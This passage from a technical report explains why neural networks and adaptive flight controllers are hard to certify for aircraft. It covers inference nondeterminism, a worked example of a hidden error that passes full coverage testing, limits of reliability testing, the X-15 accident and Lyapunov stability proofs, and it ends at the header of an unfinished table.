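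Such differences hardly matter when the output is a runway's position in metres, but they can matter when it is a choice between near-equal options, especially if each choice affects the next, as in a language model. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model's two leading candidates for the next word had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%. Their order reversed on a different hardware setup, and the rest of the answer diverged.

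The researchers ran four language models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests a server processes together). They turned sampling off, so each model always output its most probable token. In bfloat16, one model's accuracy still had a standard deviation across the 12 setups of about 9 points on a set of competition mathematics problems and about 1 point on a second mathematics test. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero on the first test and close to zero on the second.

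In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab concluded that the main cause of this kind of variation is the changing load on the server, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many engineers had blamed parallel units finishing in an unpredictable order, but the lab argued that the usual calculation contains almost no operations affected by that order. An aircraft computer that always processes one camera image at a time, with the same program on the same type of chip, should largely avoid the variation caused by changing batch sizes.

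### What repeatable inference costs

Thinking Machines Lab made inference, the running of a trained model, repeatable by writing kernels (small programs that run on a GPU) that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, a language model gave bit-for-bit identical output in 1,000 runs, with an overhead of about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, reduced the overhead to about 34%.

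The slowdown varies with the setup. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output cut the speed of an entire batch by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower kernels. It proposes running the fast kernels, checking the output, and redoing the work where the check fails. Zhao and colleagues measured one generation step at 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels and 88.4 with fixed-order ones. Their method, which keeps the standard kernels for most operations and pads the batch with dummy entries so that its size never changes, took 32.6 milliseconds. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch size and leaves the standard kernels unchanged.

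These methods need checking, because a mode with "deterministic" in its name may not be deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, in four configurations. They varied the batch, how the program split the prompt, and how it reused earlier results. With one model, three of the configurations gave bit-for-bit identical results in every comparison, but with another, all four produced mismatches in every category of test.

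Qin and colleagues built a system with a machine-checked proof of repeatability, and its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable modes but was slower than the ordinary modes of both programs. The proof holds for a fixed model and deployment configuration and assumes that the compiler translates the kernels faithfully. An applicant who tested a network on a laboratory GPU would still have to show that the network behaves the same way on the aircraft's processor. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's objectives require the applicant to document every transformation between the two environments and show that none degrades the model's behaviour.

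### Timing and noise

A program can also produce the right result too late. When it runs several threads (sequences of instructions that share a processor's memory), their steps may interleave differently each time, and the output may change if one thread reads a value before another has updated it. Wilkinson and colleagues think such a program can still count as deterministic if its designers have dealt with these conflicts and the whole computation finishes before its deadline, even if the timing of individual calculations varies.

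Noise comes from outside the program. Sensors fluctuate and turbulence never repeats exactly, so two approaches to the same runway produce different inputs. Conventional software has always faced this problem, and engineers handle it with filters, safety margins and tests on abnormal inputs. It is harder to show that these measures are enough for a learned component. A programmer can usually find the thresholds at which a conventional program changes its output, but a neural network may have many thresholds that nobody placed deliberately, and a small amount of noise can push an input across one.

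### Nondeterminism, opacity and unpredictability

People also often call a system nondeterministic because it is opaque or unpredictable, but neither property requires randomness. A system is opaque if people cannot tell from its design why it produces a given output, and unpredictable if they cannot say in advance what it will do.

A frozen runway detector on suitable hardware is deterministic but opaque. Other systems are transparent even though they behave randomly. Suppose two radios transmit at once and block each other, and each then waits for an interval chosen at random from eight before trying again. Their choices can't be predicted, but anyone who reads the rule can calculate that the chance of a second collision is one in eight. In the experiment by Kwok and colleagues, training was fully deterministic, but its result was still unpredictable in practice because changing one weight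 could lead to a different network.

Specialists also confuse these properties. Nguyen's NASA presentation *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (2018) defines nondeterminism by whether one can predict what an adaptive system will do. Wilkinson and colleagues set out to contrast adaptive systems with deterministic ones, but found that an adaptive system could be either deterministic or nondeterministic. They called the terms "complex" and stopped using them.

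People still disagree about whether "nondeterministic" is a fair criticism of machine learning. Delseny and colleagues have good reason to call learning algorithms stochastic during development, because the training data are only a sample of what the component will meet and the optimisation may stop at a solution that is not the best available. A frozen model is therefore one of many that the same process could have produced, and the seed experiments show how much those models can differ.

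Aerospace America's *Myths Busted* reports that a panel of specialists from NASA and three companies listed "All AI is non-deterministic" among the myths about certification. The companies have a commercial interest in the answer, but the panel is right about frozen models. Bezzecchi and colleagues go further and describe the outputs of machine learning as "neither random nor unpredictable", because a model responds consistently to inputs like those in its training data. This is too strong as a general claim, since their own paper lists unintended behaviour in edge cases as hard to detect, and engineers cannot predict behaviour they cannot detect beforehand.

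The complaint about nondeterminism is accurate for training and for algorithms that make random choices in flight. For a frozen network, it can lead an applicant to pursue the wrong remedy. Engineers could run a runway detector a thousand times on one image, get bit-identical outputs, and learn nothing about how it will handle the next image. Cofer, who sat on the panel, named unintended behaviour as the main way AI systems are unsafe and proposed more validation data as the remedy.

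## Why the absence of unintended functionality is hard to show

A claim that a component does nothing unintended covers every input it could receive and every internal state it could be in, while a test checks only one input in one state. A single wrong result refutes the claim, but proving it by testing would require checking every case, which is rarely possible. For example, a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ forms.

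Conventional programs also have too many inputs to test, but engineers can use the structure of the code to group them. The spoiler program described earlier never uses airspeed, so the result of a test at one airspeed holds at every airspeed. Engineers apply similar reasoning to a whole program through traceability and structural coverage. They show that each of a limited number of lines of code has a requirement and has run in a test, instead of making a claim about an unmanageable number of inputs. This works only if unwanted behaviour comes from unwanted code, which is rarely true of a neural network.

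The applicant also needs a way to tell which behaviour is unwanted. A collection of images used in place of written requirements may not provide this. If no image shows a runway half covered by snow, the developers may have no record of what the detector should report in that case. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) attributes the general problem to the lack of the engineering principles that guide ordinary design.

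### Traceability

No weight in a network can be traced to a requirement, and the code that runs the network doesn't help, because the same lines could serve many different tasks. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) therefore calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to networks.

An applicant could instead trace the whole network to the requirement to find the runway. That link is real but too coarse to reveal unintended functionality. A reviewer could likewise trace the entire spoiler program, including the leftover Bench_Test input, to the requirement to raise the spoilers after landing. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), lists traceability as evidence for learned components only "where applicable".

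### Coverage

The central calculation in a common kind of network takes only a few lines, whether the network has ten units or ten million:

```
for each unit, layer by layer:
    z := bias + sum of (weight × input)
    if z > 0 then output := z else output := 0
```

Running the network on one image executes every line of its code. The image will normally make *z* positive in some units and negative in others, so the code's only decision is true for some units and false for others. That decision has a single condition, so the same image also satisfies MC/DC, the coverage criterion for level A software. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network.

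A network therefore leaves no unexecuted code to investigate. Cofer concludes that structural coverage of a network cannot detect unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether existing standards are compatible with machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development assurance is not enough on its own.

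### A spike between the tests

A small example shows how a network can pass its tests with full coverage and still contain a dangerous error. Suppose a component converts a sensor reading *x*, between 0 and 100, into a speed command in knots, and does so correctly. Now add this term to its output:

*k*[*r*(*x* − *a*) − 2*r*(*x* − *a* − *d*) + *r*(*x* − *a* − 2*d*)]

Here *r*(*z*) is the larger of *z* and 0, which is the rule each unit applies in the code above, so three extra units are enough to produce the term. Each unit is off while its *z* is negative and on once *z* is positive.

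| Reading | Units switched on | Amount added to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Below *a* | None | 0 |
| From *a* to *a* + *d* | First | *k*(*x* − *a*), which rises to *kd* |
| From *a* + *d* to *a* + 2*d* | First and second | *k*(*a* + 2*d* − *x*), which falls back to 0 |
| Above *a* + 2*d* | All three | 0, because the three parts cancel |

With *a* = 10, *d* = 0.01 and *k* = 10,000, the term is zero except between 10 and 10.02, where it spikes to 100. For readings in that band, the component commands up to 100 knots too much.

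A test at *x* = 5 leaves the three added units off, and a test at *x* = 50 switches them all on. The component gives the right answer both times. The two tests exercise both outcomes of each added unit's decision, so coverage would be complete even if the testers measured it separately for every unit.

Random testing is likely to find the spike only after many tests. If *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, each test has a 1 in 5,000 chance of landing in the band. The chance that *n* tests all miss is (1 − 0.0002)ⁿ, which drops to 5% after about 15,000 tests. If the fault appeared only when two independent readings each fell in a band that narrow, reaching the same 5% would take about 75 million tests.

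A fault that random tests rarely hit may still occur often in service. If the reading falls steadily from 100 to 0 during a 1,000-second descent and the computer samples it ten times a second, successive samples are 0.01 apart, so at least one lands inside the spike on every flight. A single simulated descent would therefore reveal an error that thousands of random readings could miss. The usefulness of a set of tests depends on how closely it resembles actual use.

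Unwanted behavior is also harder to remove from a network than from a conventional program, where the usual remedy is to delete the part responsible. Each added unit computes a simple ramp, and the hazard comes from their sum. If only the third unit were deleted, the other two would not cancel above 10.02, and at a reading of 50 the output would be wrong by about 400,000 knots. A reviewer could still find all three units in this example and remove them together, but in a trained network the units that produce a spike may also contribute to correct answers elsewhere.

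### Why passing tests say little about the gaps

Engineers who test a bridge with a heavy load can usually infer that it will hold a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that engineers can't make the same inference about software, because its failures come from particular combinations of events and no general measure of stress increases as failure approaches.

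The networks in question are somewhat different because they are continuous functions, so a small enough change in the input produces only a small change in the output. Continuity alone does not help much, since the spike is continuous too. Testers also need to know how steep the function can be. If they knew that the component's error could change by at most 10,000 knots per unit of reading, they could calculate how closely to space their tests. Two passing tests a distance *s* apart would limit the error between them to 10,000 × *s*/2 knots. Keeping the error within 1 knot would require tests 0.0002 apart, or about 500,000 tests over the full range.

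That is practical for one sensor reading, and Cofer thinks dense testing can provide sufficient coverage for some simple systems. But the number of tests multiplies with each additional input. With only 10,000 values per reading, a component that takes five readings would need 10²⁰ tests, and a camera image contains thousands of readings. Formal proof can sometimes cover a whole region of inputs without testing each point.

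### Behaviour that comes from the data

Ordinary training could leave something like the spike in place, even though nobody would write it deliberately. If no training example has a reading between 10 and 10.02, the loss is the same with or without the spike, so minimising the loss does not require removing it.

In *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer attributes the problem to this dependence on data. Unintended behaviour may emerge from the training data, and a new kind of input may cause "novel activations" in the network that lead to unexpected and possibly dangerous outputs. The spike fits this description because between 10 and 10.02 some of the added units are on while others are off, which happens at no other reading.

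Cofer and colleagues produced such behaviour on purpose while testing a safety monitor. They used a network that estimates the position of a taxiway's centreline from camera images so that the aircraft can steer along it. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, when it steered badly enough for the monitor to intervene. A reviewer comparing this version with a properly trained one could find the same code and arrangement of units, because the fault came from the choice of training images.

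Besides missing data, Vidot and colleagues list biased data, wrong labels and an inadequate training process as causes of unintended functionality. A wrong label can be harder to notice than missing data because the network may learn it successfully. If the test images are mislabelled in the same way, the network's wrong answers will count as passes.

### How much failure-free testing is enough

If testers cannot rule out failures, they can try to show that failures are rare. Suppose a component fails at a constant average rate of *p* per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is about e^(−*pt*), which falls to 5% when *pt* is about 3. Testers therefore need about 3/*p* hours of testing without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *p*.

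| Failure rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free testing needed | Equivalent continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 hours | About 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 hours | About 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million hours | About 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion hours | About 342,000 years |

The last three rates are the limits for major, hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions. DO-178C does not require anyone to show them for software, but testing would have to show them if it were the only evidence. The tests must also resemble real flying, and the component must not change during them. If it fails once, the testers need about 4.7/*p* hours in total.

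Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing alone cannot support such claims. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such an expensive system.

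Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for someone with no earlier opinion about a system, the chance that it will survive another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Stronger confidence has to come from what the person believed before the test. In one of their examples, testers want even odds that a system will survive a million hours, but they will test it for only a thousand. They can reach that confidence only if they essentially had it at the start.

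A good record with the same development method could support such a belief, but only weakly. If *n* earlier projects all succeeded and nobody had a prior view of the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance that the next project succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 11/12 after ten successes. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and no one has a convincing way to measure that similarity.

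Redundancy does not remove the difficulty either. Suppose three versions of a program vote, and each fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli show that confirming this independence would take the same impractical amount of testing. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that versions can fail together even if the programming teams never spoke to each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Learned components can also share gaps in their training data. If several networks are trained only on morning images, for example, none of them has been trained on afternoon images.

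### Faster computers and the old limits

Testers can now simulate far more hours of operation than they could in 1993. At ten inputs a second, 3 billion hours of flight is about 10¹⁴ inputs. If one machine could run a small network on a million inputs a second, 100 machines would get through them all in under two weeks. Butler and Finelli expected faster testing to help little, partly because checking an answer often takes longer than computing it.

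In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper and acknowledge that cheap simulation has eased the problem of test time. The doubts then concern the test equipment and the oracle, the means of deciding whether each answer is right. A simulator would have to reproduce rare combinations of light, weather and sensor faults realistically and at about the right frequency. Running it for longer will not help if it never generates one of those combinations. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers have attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

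People have drawn opposite lessons from these results. Littlewood and Strigini thought that DO-178B called for extreme reliability and then accepted other, insufficient evidence in place of a demonstration. Some readers use the same arguments to defend the standard, saying it was right not to ask for something that nobody can demonstrate. This defence is more persuasive for conventional software than for neural networks, because evaluators without a demonstrated reliability figure can still read the design of conventional software, but not that of a neural network.

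### What nondeterminism adds

None of these difficulties depends on randomness. The spike is in a fixed, deterministic function and appears every time *x* is 10.01. Nondeterminism adds to these difficulties in ways that depend on its source.

A component that makes random choices as it runs needs repeated tests on the same input. To be 95% confident that it fails on a particular input no more than once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 3,000 runs on that input without a failure. Doing this for each of 15,000 inputs would take 45 million runs. Testers who want only the overall failure rate can use a new input for each run, because each run then samples both the variation between inputs and the component's random choices. But they learn little from that average about how the component handles an engine failure or a blocked runway, the cases that most concern a safety engineer.

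Testing has to start again after retraining. A developer who finds the spike may add examples near *x* = 10 and train a new model, which could have a different spike at 70. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with ordinary repairs. Most statistical models of debugging assume that every repair works, but a bad repair could do unlimited harm. Littlewood and Strigini see only one way to gain confidence in a repair, which is to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. Retraining can change every weight in the network, while a programmer's repair may alter a few lines.

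An adaptive component goes through such changes in service. Written as a network, the spike has output weights of 10,000, −20,000 and 10,000. Suppose adaptation changes the middle weight to −19,900, a change of half a percent. The three parts no longer cancel above 10.02, and at *x* = 50 the component commands 3,999 knots too much. The component did pass the earlier test at 50, but that result is evidence about parameters it no longer uses.

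In their study for the FAA, Wilkinson and colleagues explain that testers cannot check all the parameter values in advance, because the parameters are real numbers and even a restricted range contains infinitely many values. Testers also may not know the right output for a test, because it depends on a learned state that they cannot observe. The researchers found no established way to divide the learned states into a manageable number of groups, or to measure how many of them the tests had covered. They describe the difficulty of testing as "insuperable unless guided by analysis".

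An applicant might reply that the learning rule is fixed and the parameters are part of the program's internal state, so testers should run the whole program, including its learning, through realistic histories. The evidence then remains valid after each update, but the testers have to sample entire histories instead of single inputs. Butler and Finelli warn that if the chance of failure varies during a mission, testers must estimate it separately for each point of interest, which takes even more testing than estimating a constant rate. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that flight controllers using learning algorithms had not reached commercial service, and gave the certification process as the reason.

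### Which behaviour counts as unintended

Specialists also disagree about what counts as unintended functionality. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, in meetings with industry, has used a definition based on the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which a learned component is meant to work. Under this definition, a model's output is intended behaviour if the input is inside the ODD and unintended behaviour if the input is outside it.

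Cofer uses a wider definition that includes three kinds of problem:

- **Generalisation.** The model responds badly to an input that is inside the ODD but lies between the training examples.
- **Stability.** A small disturbance to an input near a training example causes a large change in the output.
- **Robustness.** The model responds badly near the boundary of the ODD.

The spike is between 10 and 10.02, well inside a domain of 0 to 100. It is unintended behaviour under Cofer's definition but an error in the intended behaviour under the FAA's.

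The same disagreement arises with a real network. Cofer reports an analysis of a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. When two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turns its own aircraft away from the other, as the engineers expected. But it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance they considered. Cofer calls this unintended behaviour, although a collision-avoidance system exists to handle situations like an oncoming aircraft.

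The narrower definition has a practical advantage because wrong answers inside the ODD and inputs from outside it need different remedies. Developers can reduce wrong answers with better data and training, but they need a way to detect inputs from outside the ODD. The FAA still covers errors inside the ODD, since its list of characteristics for applicants to address includes the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data.

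The choice of definition still affects what evidence seems sufficient. Averaged over all readings from 0 to 100, the spike adds an error of only 0.01 knots, so the component could easily meet a limit on average error while sometimes commanding 100 knots too much. A sensitivity requirement would expose the spike only if the applicant checked sensitivity inside the narrow band. An applicant who treats the spike as part of an acceptable average has less reason to check there than one who must justify confidence that no such behaviour exists.

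The FAA's definition also depends heavily on how the applicant describes the ODD. If the ODD for the taxiway network is "daylight", the network's poor steering in the afternoon is an error in intended behaviour. If the ODD is "morning", the same steering is unintended behaviour, and the aircraft needs a way to stop using the network at noon. No short description can settle every case, because an image may fall within every stated limit on light, weather and distance and still be unlike anything in the training data.

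In conventional software, tests mainly find wrong answers, while tracing and coverage find extra functions. In a neural network, tests have to find both, which is a good reason to prefer the wider definition when deciding how much evidence to require.

Other wordings set a target that depends on consequences. The Air Current's glossary describes development assurance as giving confidence that systems are free of "unacceptable unintended behavior". Agogino and colleagues ask for evidence that a learned component does not contribute to failure conditions of the aircraft. A spike a thousandth as high would add at most 0.1 knots to the speed command. Under either wording, the applicant could leave that spike in the network after showing that an error of that size is harmless.

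## Adaptive flight control: where novel algorithms meet the requirement

Flight controllers that retune themselves raised these problems decades before anyone proposed using neural networks to find runways. The X-15 rocket plane carried such a controller in the 1960s, and the 2015 NASA study that described the preference for a transparent design was about adaptive systems. The learning rule can be a single readable line, so an evaluator can fully understand the code and still not know how the aircraft will respond after the controller has been learning for an hour.

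A flight controller compares the motion the pilot has commanded with the motion the sensors measure, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. Numbers called gains set how strongly it reacts. The right gains depend on speed and altitude, so engineers usually calculate many sets in advance and have the computer look up the one it needs, a method called gain scheduling. An aircraft often has as many as 30 sets, according to Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls*. Each set is fixed, and Wilkinson and colleagues left gain scheduling out of their study for the FAA because the ordinary methods of DO-178 can verify it. An adaptive controller instead calculates its gains in flight from how the aircraft responds.

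### Model reference adaptive control

In model reference adaptive control, the computer runs a small simulation of an ideal aircraft alongside the real one. It sends both the same command and adjusts its gains until the real aircraft moves like the ideal one.

Take pitch rate, the speed at which the nose rises, in degrees per second. Let *r* be the rate the pilot commands and *q* the rate the aircraft achieves. The aircraft obeys

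rate of change of *q* = *aq* + *u*

where *u* is the effect of the control surfaces and *a* describes the aircraft's natural damping. A healthy aircraft has *a* = −1. The design then needs four more lines:

- **Reference model:** rate of change of *q*ₘ = 2(*r* − *q*ₘ)
- **Controller:** *u* = 2*r* − *θq*
- **Tracking error:** *e* = *q* − *q*ₘ
- **Update law:** rate of change of *θ* = *γeq*

The reference model closes most of the gap to a new command within a second. The adaptive gain *θ* is the damping the controller adds, and *γ* sets how fast the controller adjusts it. If the nose is rising faster than it should, *e* and *q* are both positive, so *θ* grows and the controller damps the motion more strongly. With *θ* = 1, the healthy aircraft matches the model exactly.

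Now suppose damage to the tail removes the natural damping, so that *a* becomes 0, while the pilot holds a command of 5. With *θ* fixed at 1, the pitch rate would settle at 10, twice what the pilot asked for. The table shows what happens if the controller adapts instead, with *γ* = 0.1 and ten updates a second.

| Seconds after damage | Pitch rate *q* | Error *e* | Gain *θ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
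| 0.5 | 6.87 | 1.87 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 6.53 | 1.53 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 4.66 | −0.34 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 4.97 | −0.03 | 1.98 |

The gain overshoots and then settles close to 2, the value that makes up for the lost damping, even though the controller receives no information about the damage.

A reviewer could trace every line of this program to a requirement, and any test flight would execute all of it. But the value 1.98 appears in no design document, because it depends on the damage and on how the pilot flew afterwards.

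Real damage changes an aircraft in more complicated ways, so designers replace the single term *θq* with a neural network, a sum of many terms that each have their own weight and update. Nguyen gives examples in which the terms are products such as airspeed squared times angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). An optional hidden layer gives the network more freedom to form its own combinations.

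A drawback is that the weights may have no single correct value. If two sensors on the same wing report nearly the same acceleration, many pairs of weights give the same total, and testers cannot tell from the data which pair is right. Jacklin concludes that testers cannot simply compare the learned weights with known answers. They usually test the learning algorithm and the controller as a unit, which does not establish whether the learning itself works properly.

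### The X-15

The X-15's controller, the Honeywell MH-96, also had a reference model but used a cruder rule for setting its gains. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* how the controller monitored its own output for oscillation at about half a cycle per second, the frequency at which instability was likely to appear first. It lowered the gain if the oscillation passed a threshold and raised it again otherwise. This kept the aircraft as responsive as possible, but always near the edge of instability.

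Only one of the three X-15s had the MH-96. Pilots generally rated that aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

On 15 November 1967 that aircraft broke up and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. NASA (2015) traces the accident to an experiment on the right wing pod. The experiment's commercial motor arced at high altitude and sent electrical disturbances into the flight systems. The aircraft began to drift and was pointing 15 degrees right of its heading at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. It then entered a spin, which *The X-15 3-65 Accident* places at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin but came out of it upside down and diving at Mach 4.7. The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, which prevented the aircraft from pulling out of the dive. It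 broke up at about 65,000 feet.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The drift and the spin came before the limit cycle, so the MH-96 did not start the accident, but it did take away the last chance of surviving it. NASA also blames a cockpit instrument that did not show which mode it was in and ground controllers who did not tell the pilot about faults they could see. Rushby's listing of the crash as "due to adaptive control" is therefore too simple.

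The limit cycle is an example of unintended behaviour that can't be removed by deleting a line of code. Engineers had thought it benign when they considered the control system alone. According to NASA, investigators later explained it with describing function analysis, an early twentieth-century method for predicting when a nonlinear control loop will oscillate. Jeb Orr, a control specialist who worked on the review, doubts that designers relying only on simulation would have found the limit cycle.

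Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, modelling the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand pitch and roll surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and dived much as the real one had. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller whose stability they could prove, the aircraft completed its manoeuvre. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller.

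The simulation cannot support such a strong claim. The researchers had no flight recording of the accident and tested only one assumed fault. Their model also never reproduced the recovery from the spin, after which the real limit cycle began. They do show that a better adaptive law can handle a fault that their reconstruction of the old law cannot.

### The F-15 and the F/A-18

In the mid-2000s NASA tried a flight controller with a neural network on an F-15 fighter. The conventional part of the controller used a mathematical model of the undamaged aircraft to work out which control surface movements would produce the desired motion. The neural network added corrections where the aircraft did not respond as the model predicted. According to Jacklin and colleagues, the network was meant to help the pilot after damage or the failure of a control surface.

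The same aircraft carried a monitor called the Confidence Tool. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, explains that the tool evaluates the network by the statistical variance of its weights, without needing to know their correct values. In a test with a 2-degree failure of the left stabilator (one half of the moving tail surface), the tool reported high confidence while the control errors were small. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one mild failure. Weights can also settle on a poor solution, so low variance does not prove that the network has learned the right thing.

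The programme also encountered pilot-induced oscillations, which Nguyen cites as a warning about how people and adaptive systems interact. In these oscillations, the pilot corrects a motion, the aircraft responds later or more strongly than expected, and the pilot then corrects in the opposite direction. An adaptive controller can make this worse because it changes the aircraft's response while the pilot is still getting used to it.

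In 2013, NASA used an F/A-18 to test a much simpler adaptive controller, with no neural network. The software was a prototype for the Space Launch System, a large rocket. A fixed controller steers the rocket, and an adaptive part raises that controller's gain when the tracking error is excessive and lowers it when unwanted frequencies appear. The F/A-18 flew more than 100 trajectories, including extreme cases, with its pitch response matched to the rocket's. NASA reports that the tests brought the algorithm closer to being ready for flight, and stresses that the design is predictable and tied directly to classical measures of stability. The design returns to a principle close to the MH-96's, but it has a fixed controller underneath, and engineers had decades of theory to check it against.

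### What a stability proof shows

Nobody can test every gain an adaptive controller might learn, so designers look for a proof that covers them all. The usual method comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The designer finds a quantity *V*, similar to energy, that is zero only when everything is as it should be, and shows that *V* can never increase.

For the damaged aircraft in the example, the right gain is 2, and a suitable quantity is

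*V* = *e*²/2 + (*θ* − 2)²/(2*γ*)

From the equations above, the error changes at the rate −2*e* − (*θ* − 2)*q*. The first part of *V* therefore changes at the rate −2*e*² − (*θ* − 2)*eq*. The update law makes the second part change at the rate +(*θ* − 2)*eq*. The two terms in *eq* cancel, so *V* changes at the rate −2*e*², which is never positive. Designers choose the update law to produce this cancellation.

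At the moment of damage, *e* is 0 and *θ* is wrong by 1, so *V* is 5. The proof shows that *V* cannot rise above 5, so the error *e* can never exceed √10, or about 3.2 degrees per second. In the table it peaked at about 2.

However, the proof does not show that *θ* reaches 2. If the pilot flies level, *q* and *e* stay at zero, *V* stays constant, and *θ* remains at its old value until the next manoeuvre. Engineers can add small deliberate disturbances to keep the controller learning, but Jacklin notes that this makes its steady performance worse.

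The proof also depends on assumptions that a real aircraft breaks.

**Continuous time.** The equations describe a controller that updates continuously, but a digital computer updates in steps. In the proof, raising the learning rate *γ* from 0.1 to 1 cuts the limit on the error from 3.2 to 1. But with ten updates a second, any *γ* above 0.8 makes small oscillations grow when the command is 5. Even the original setting of 0.1 fails if the pilot commands 15, and tests using only commands of 5 and 10 would not reveal this.

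The example has no unmodelled dynamics, because it assumes that the control surfaces respond instantly. If the actuators that move them lag by a tenth of a second, the same limits on *γ* apply even with an infinitely fast computer. Nguyen reports that, in general, raising the learning rate reduces the delay an adaptive system can tolerate.

Disturbances such as sensor noise can make the control loop unstable. Suppose the damaged aircraft is flying level and the pitch sensor has random noise of about 0.5 degrees per second. The noise enters both *q* and *e*, so each update to the gain *θ* is proportional to the noise squared. Because that is never negative, *θ* can only rise. At ten updates a second, it would pass 20, where the loop becomes unstable, in under ten minutes. Nguyen calls this parameter drift and notes that it can happen even when the disturbance stays within fixed bounds. Designers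 can prevent drift by limiting *θ* or adding a term that pulls *θ* back, but the aircraft then follows commands less accurately.

Jacklin has further objections to Lyapunov proofs. They do not show how soon the learning will finish, and an aircraft out of control may have only seconds. They also do not measure how close the system is to instability, which engineers routinely measure for fixed controllers. The proofs require a mathematical description of the aircraft in every condition of interest, and severe damage may make that description wrong. Few engineers outside the field can follow the proofs, so they may not persuade a certification official. Jacklin thinks it "highly possible" that this kind of analysis will never provide enough assurance on its own, and expects high-fidelity simulation to supply much of the evidence.

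More recent designs weaken some of these objections. Wilkinson and colleagues point to L1 adaptive control, which separates the speed of learning from the robustness of the controller, so designers can increase either without sacrificing the other. The guarantee still depends on the hardware and on assumptions about the aircraft, and someone has to check that both hold in flight.

### From a list of gaps to a list of constraints

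In a 2008 paper, Jacklin reviewed DO-178B to find which of its demands are harder to meet for an adaptive controller. Jacklin marked only six of 25 items: performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the overall certification plan and the development records. The difficulty starts with the requirements, because engineers can specify a conventional controller by its stability margins, but those margins have no fixed meaning when the gains keep changing.

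Some developers replied that existing methods could satisfy every item. Jacklin agrees that an applicant could write all the documents, but DO-178B contains no measure of whether they are good enough, and officials have no earlier approval to compare them with. Redundancy is also a problem, because two adaptive controllers of different design may reach the same end state by different routes. A disagreement between them along the way therefore does not show that either has failed.

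In a 2016 report for the FAA (TC-16/4), Wilkinson and colleagues tried to work out how a single hypothetical adaptive flight controller could be certified. They conclude that the main task is to write complete and correct requirements for the whole system before writing any software. Those requirements should include limits on what the controller may learn. The report is research, not FAA policy.

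Its five safety objectives apply easily to the pitch example. The designers must prove during development that the controller is stable and that its learning converges, stating their assumptions. In flight, monitors must check that those assumptions still hold, and limiters must keep *θ* within a range. The adaptive part must act only when it should, and switching it on or off must not jolt the aircraft. The adaptive part also must not learn from noise, which a dead band can prevent by ignoring errors too small to be informative.

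Limits of this kind give the evaluator a requirement to trace. A few lines of code can meet "*θ* shall stay between 1 and 4", a reviewer can check it, and it would stop the drift towards 20. But it does not ensure good handling, because at the ends of that range the damaged aircraft would respond to a command of 5 with a pitch rate of 10 or 2.5.

An appendix to the report goes through the objectives of DO-178 one by one. Some, such as following coding standards and keeping programs separate on a shared computer, look no harder than usual. Others need means beyond review and testing:

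| What DO-178 asks for | Why learning makes it harder | What the report proposes |
|---|---|---|
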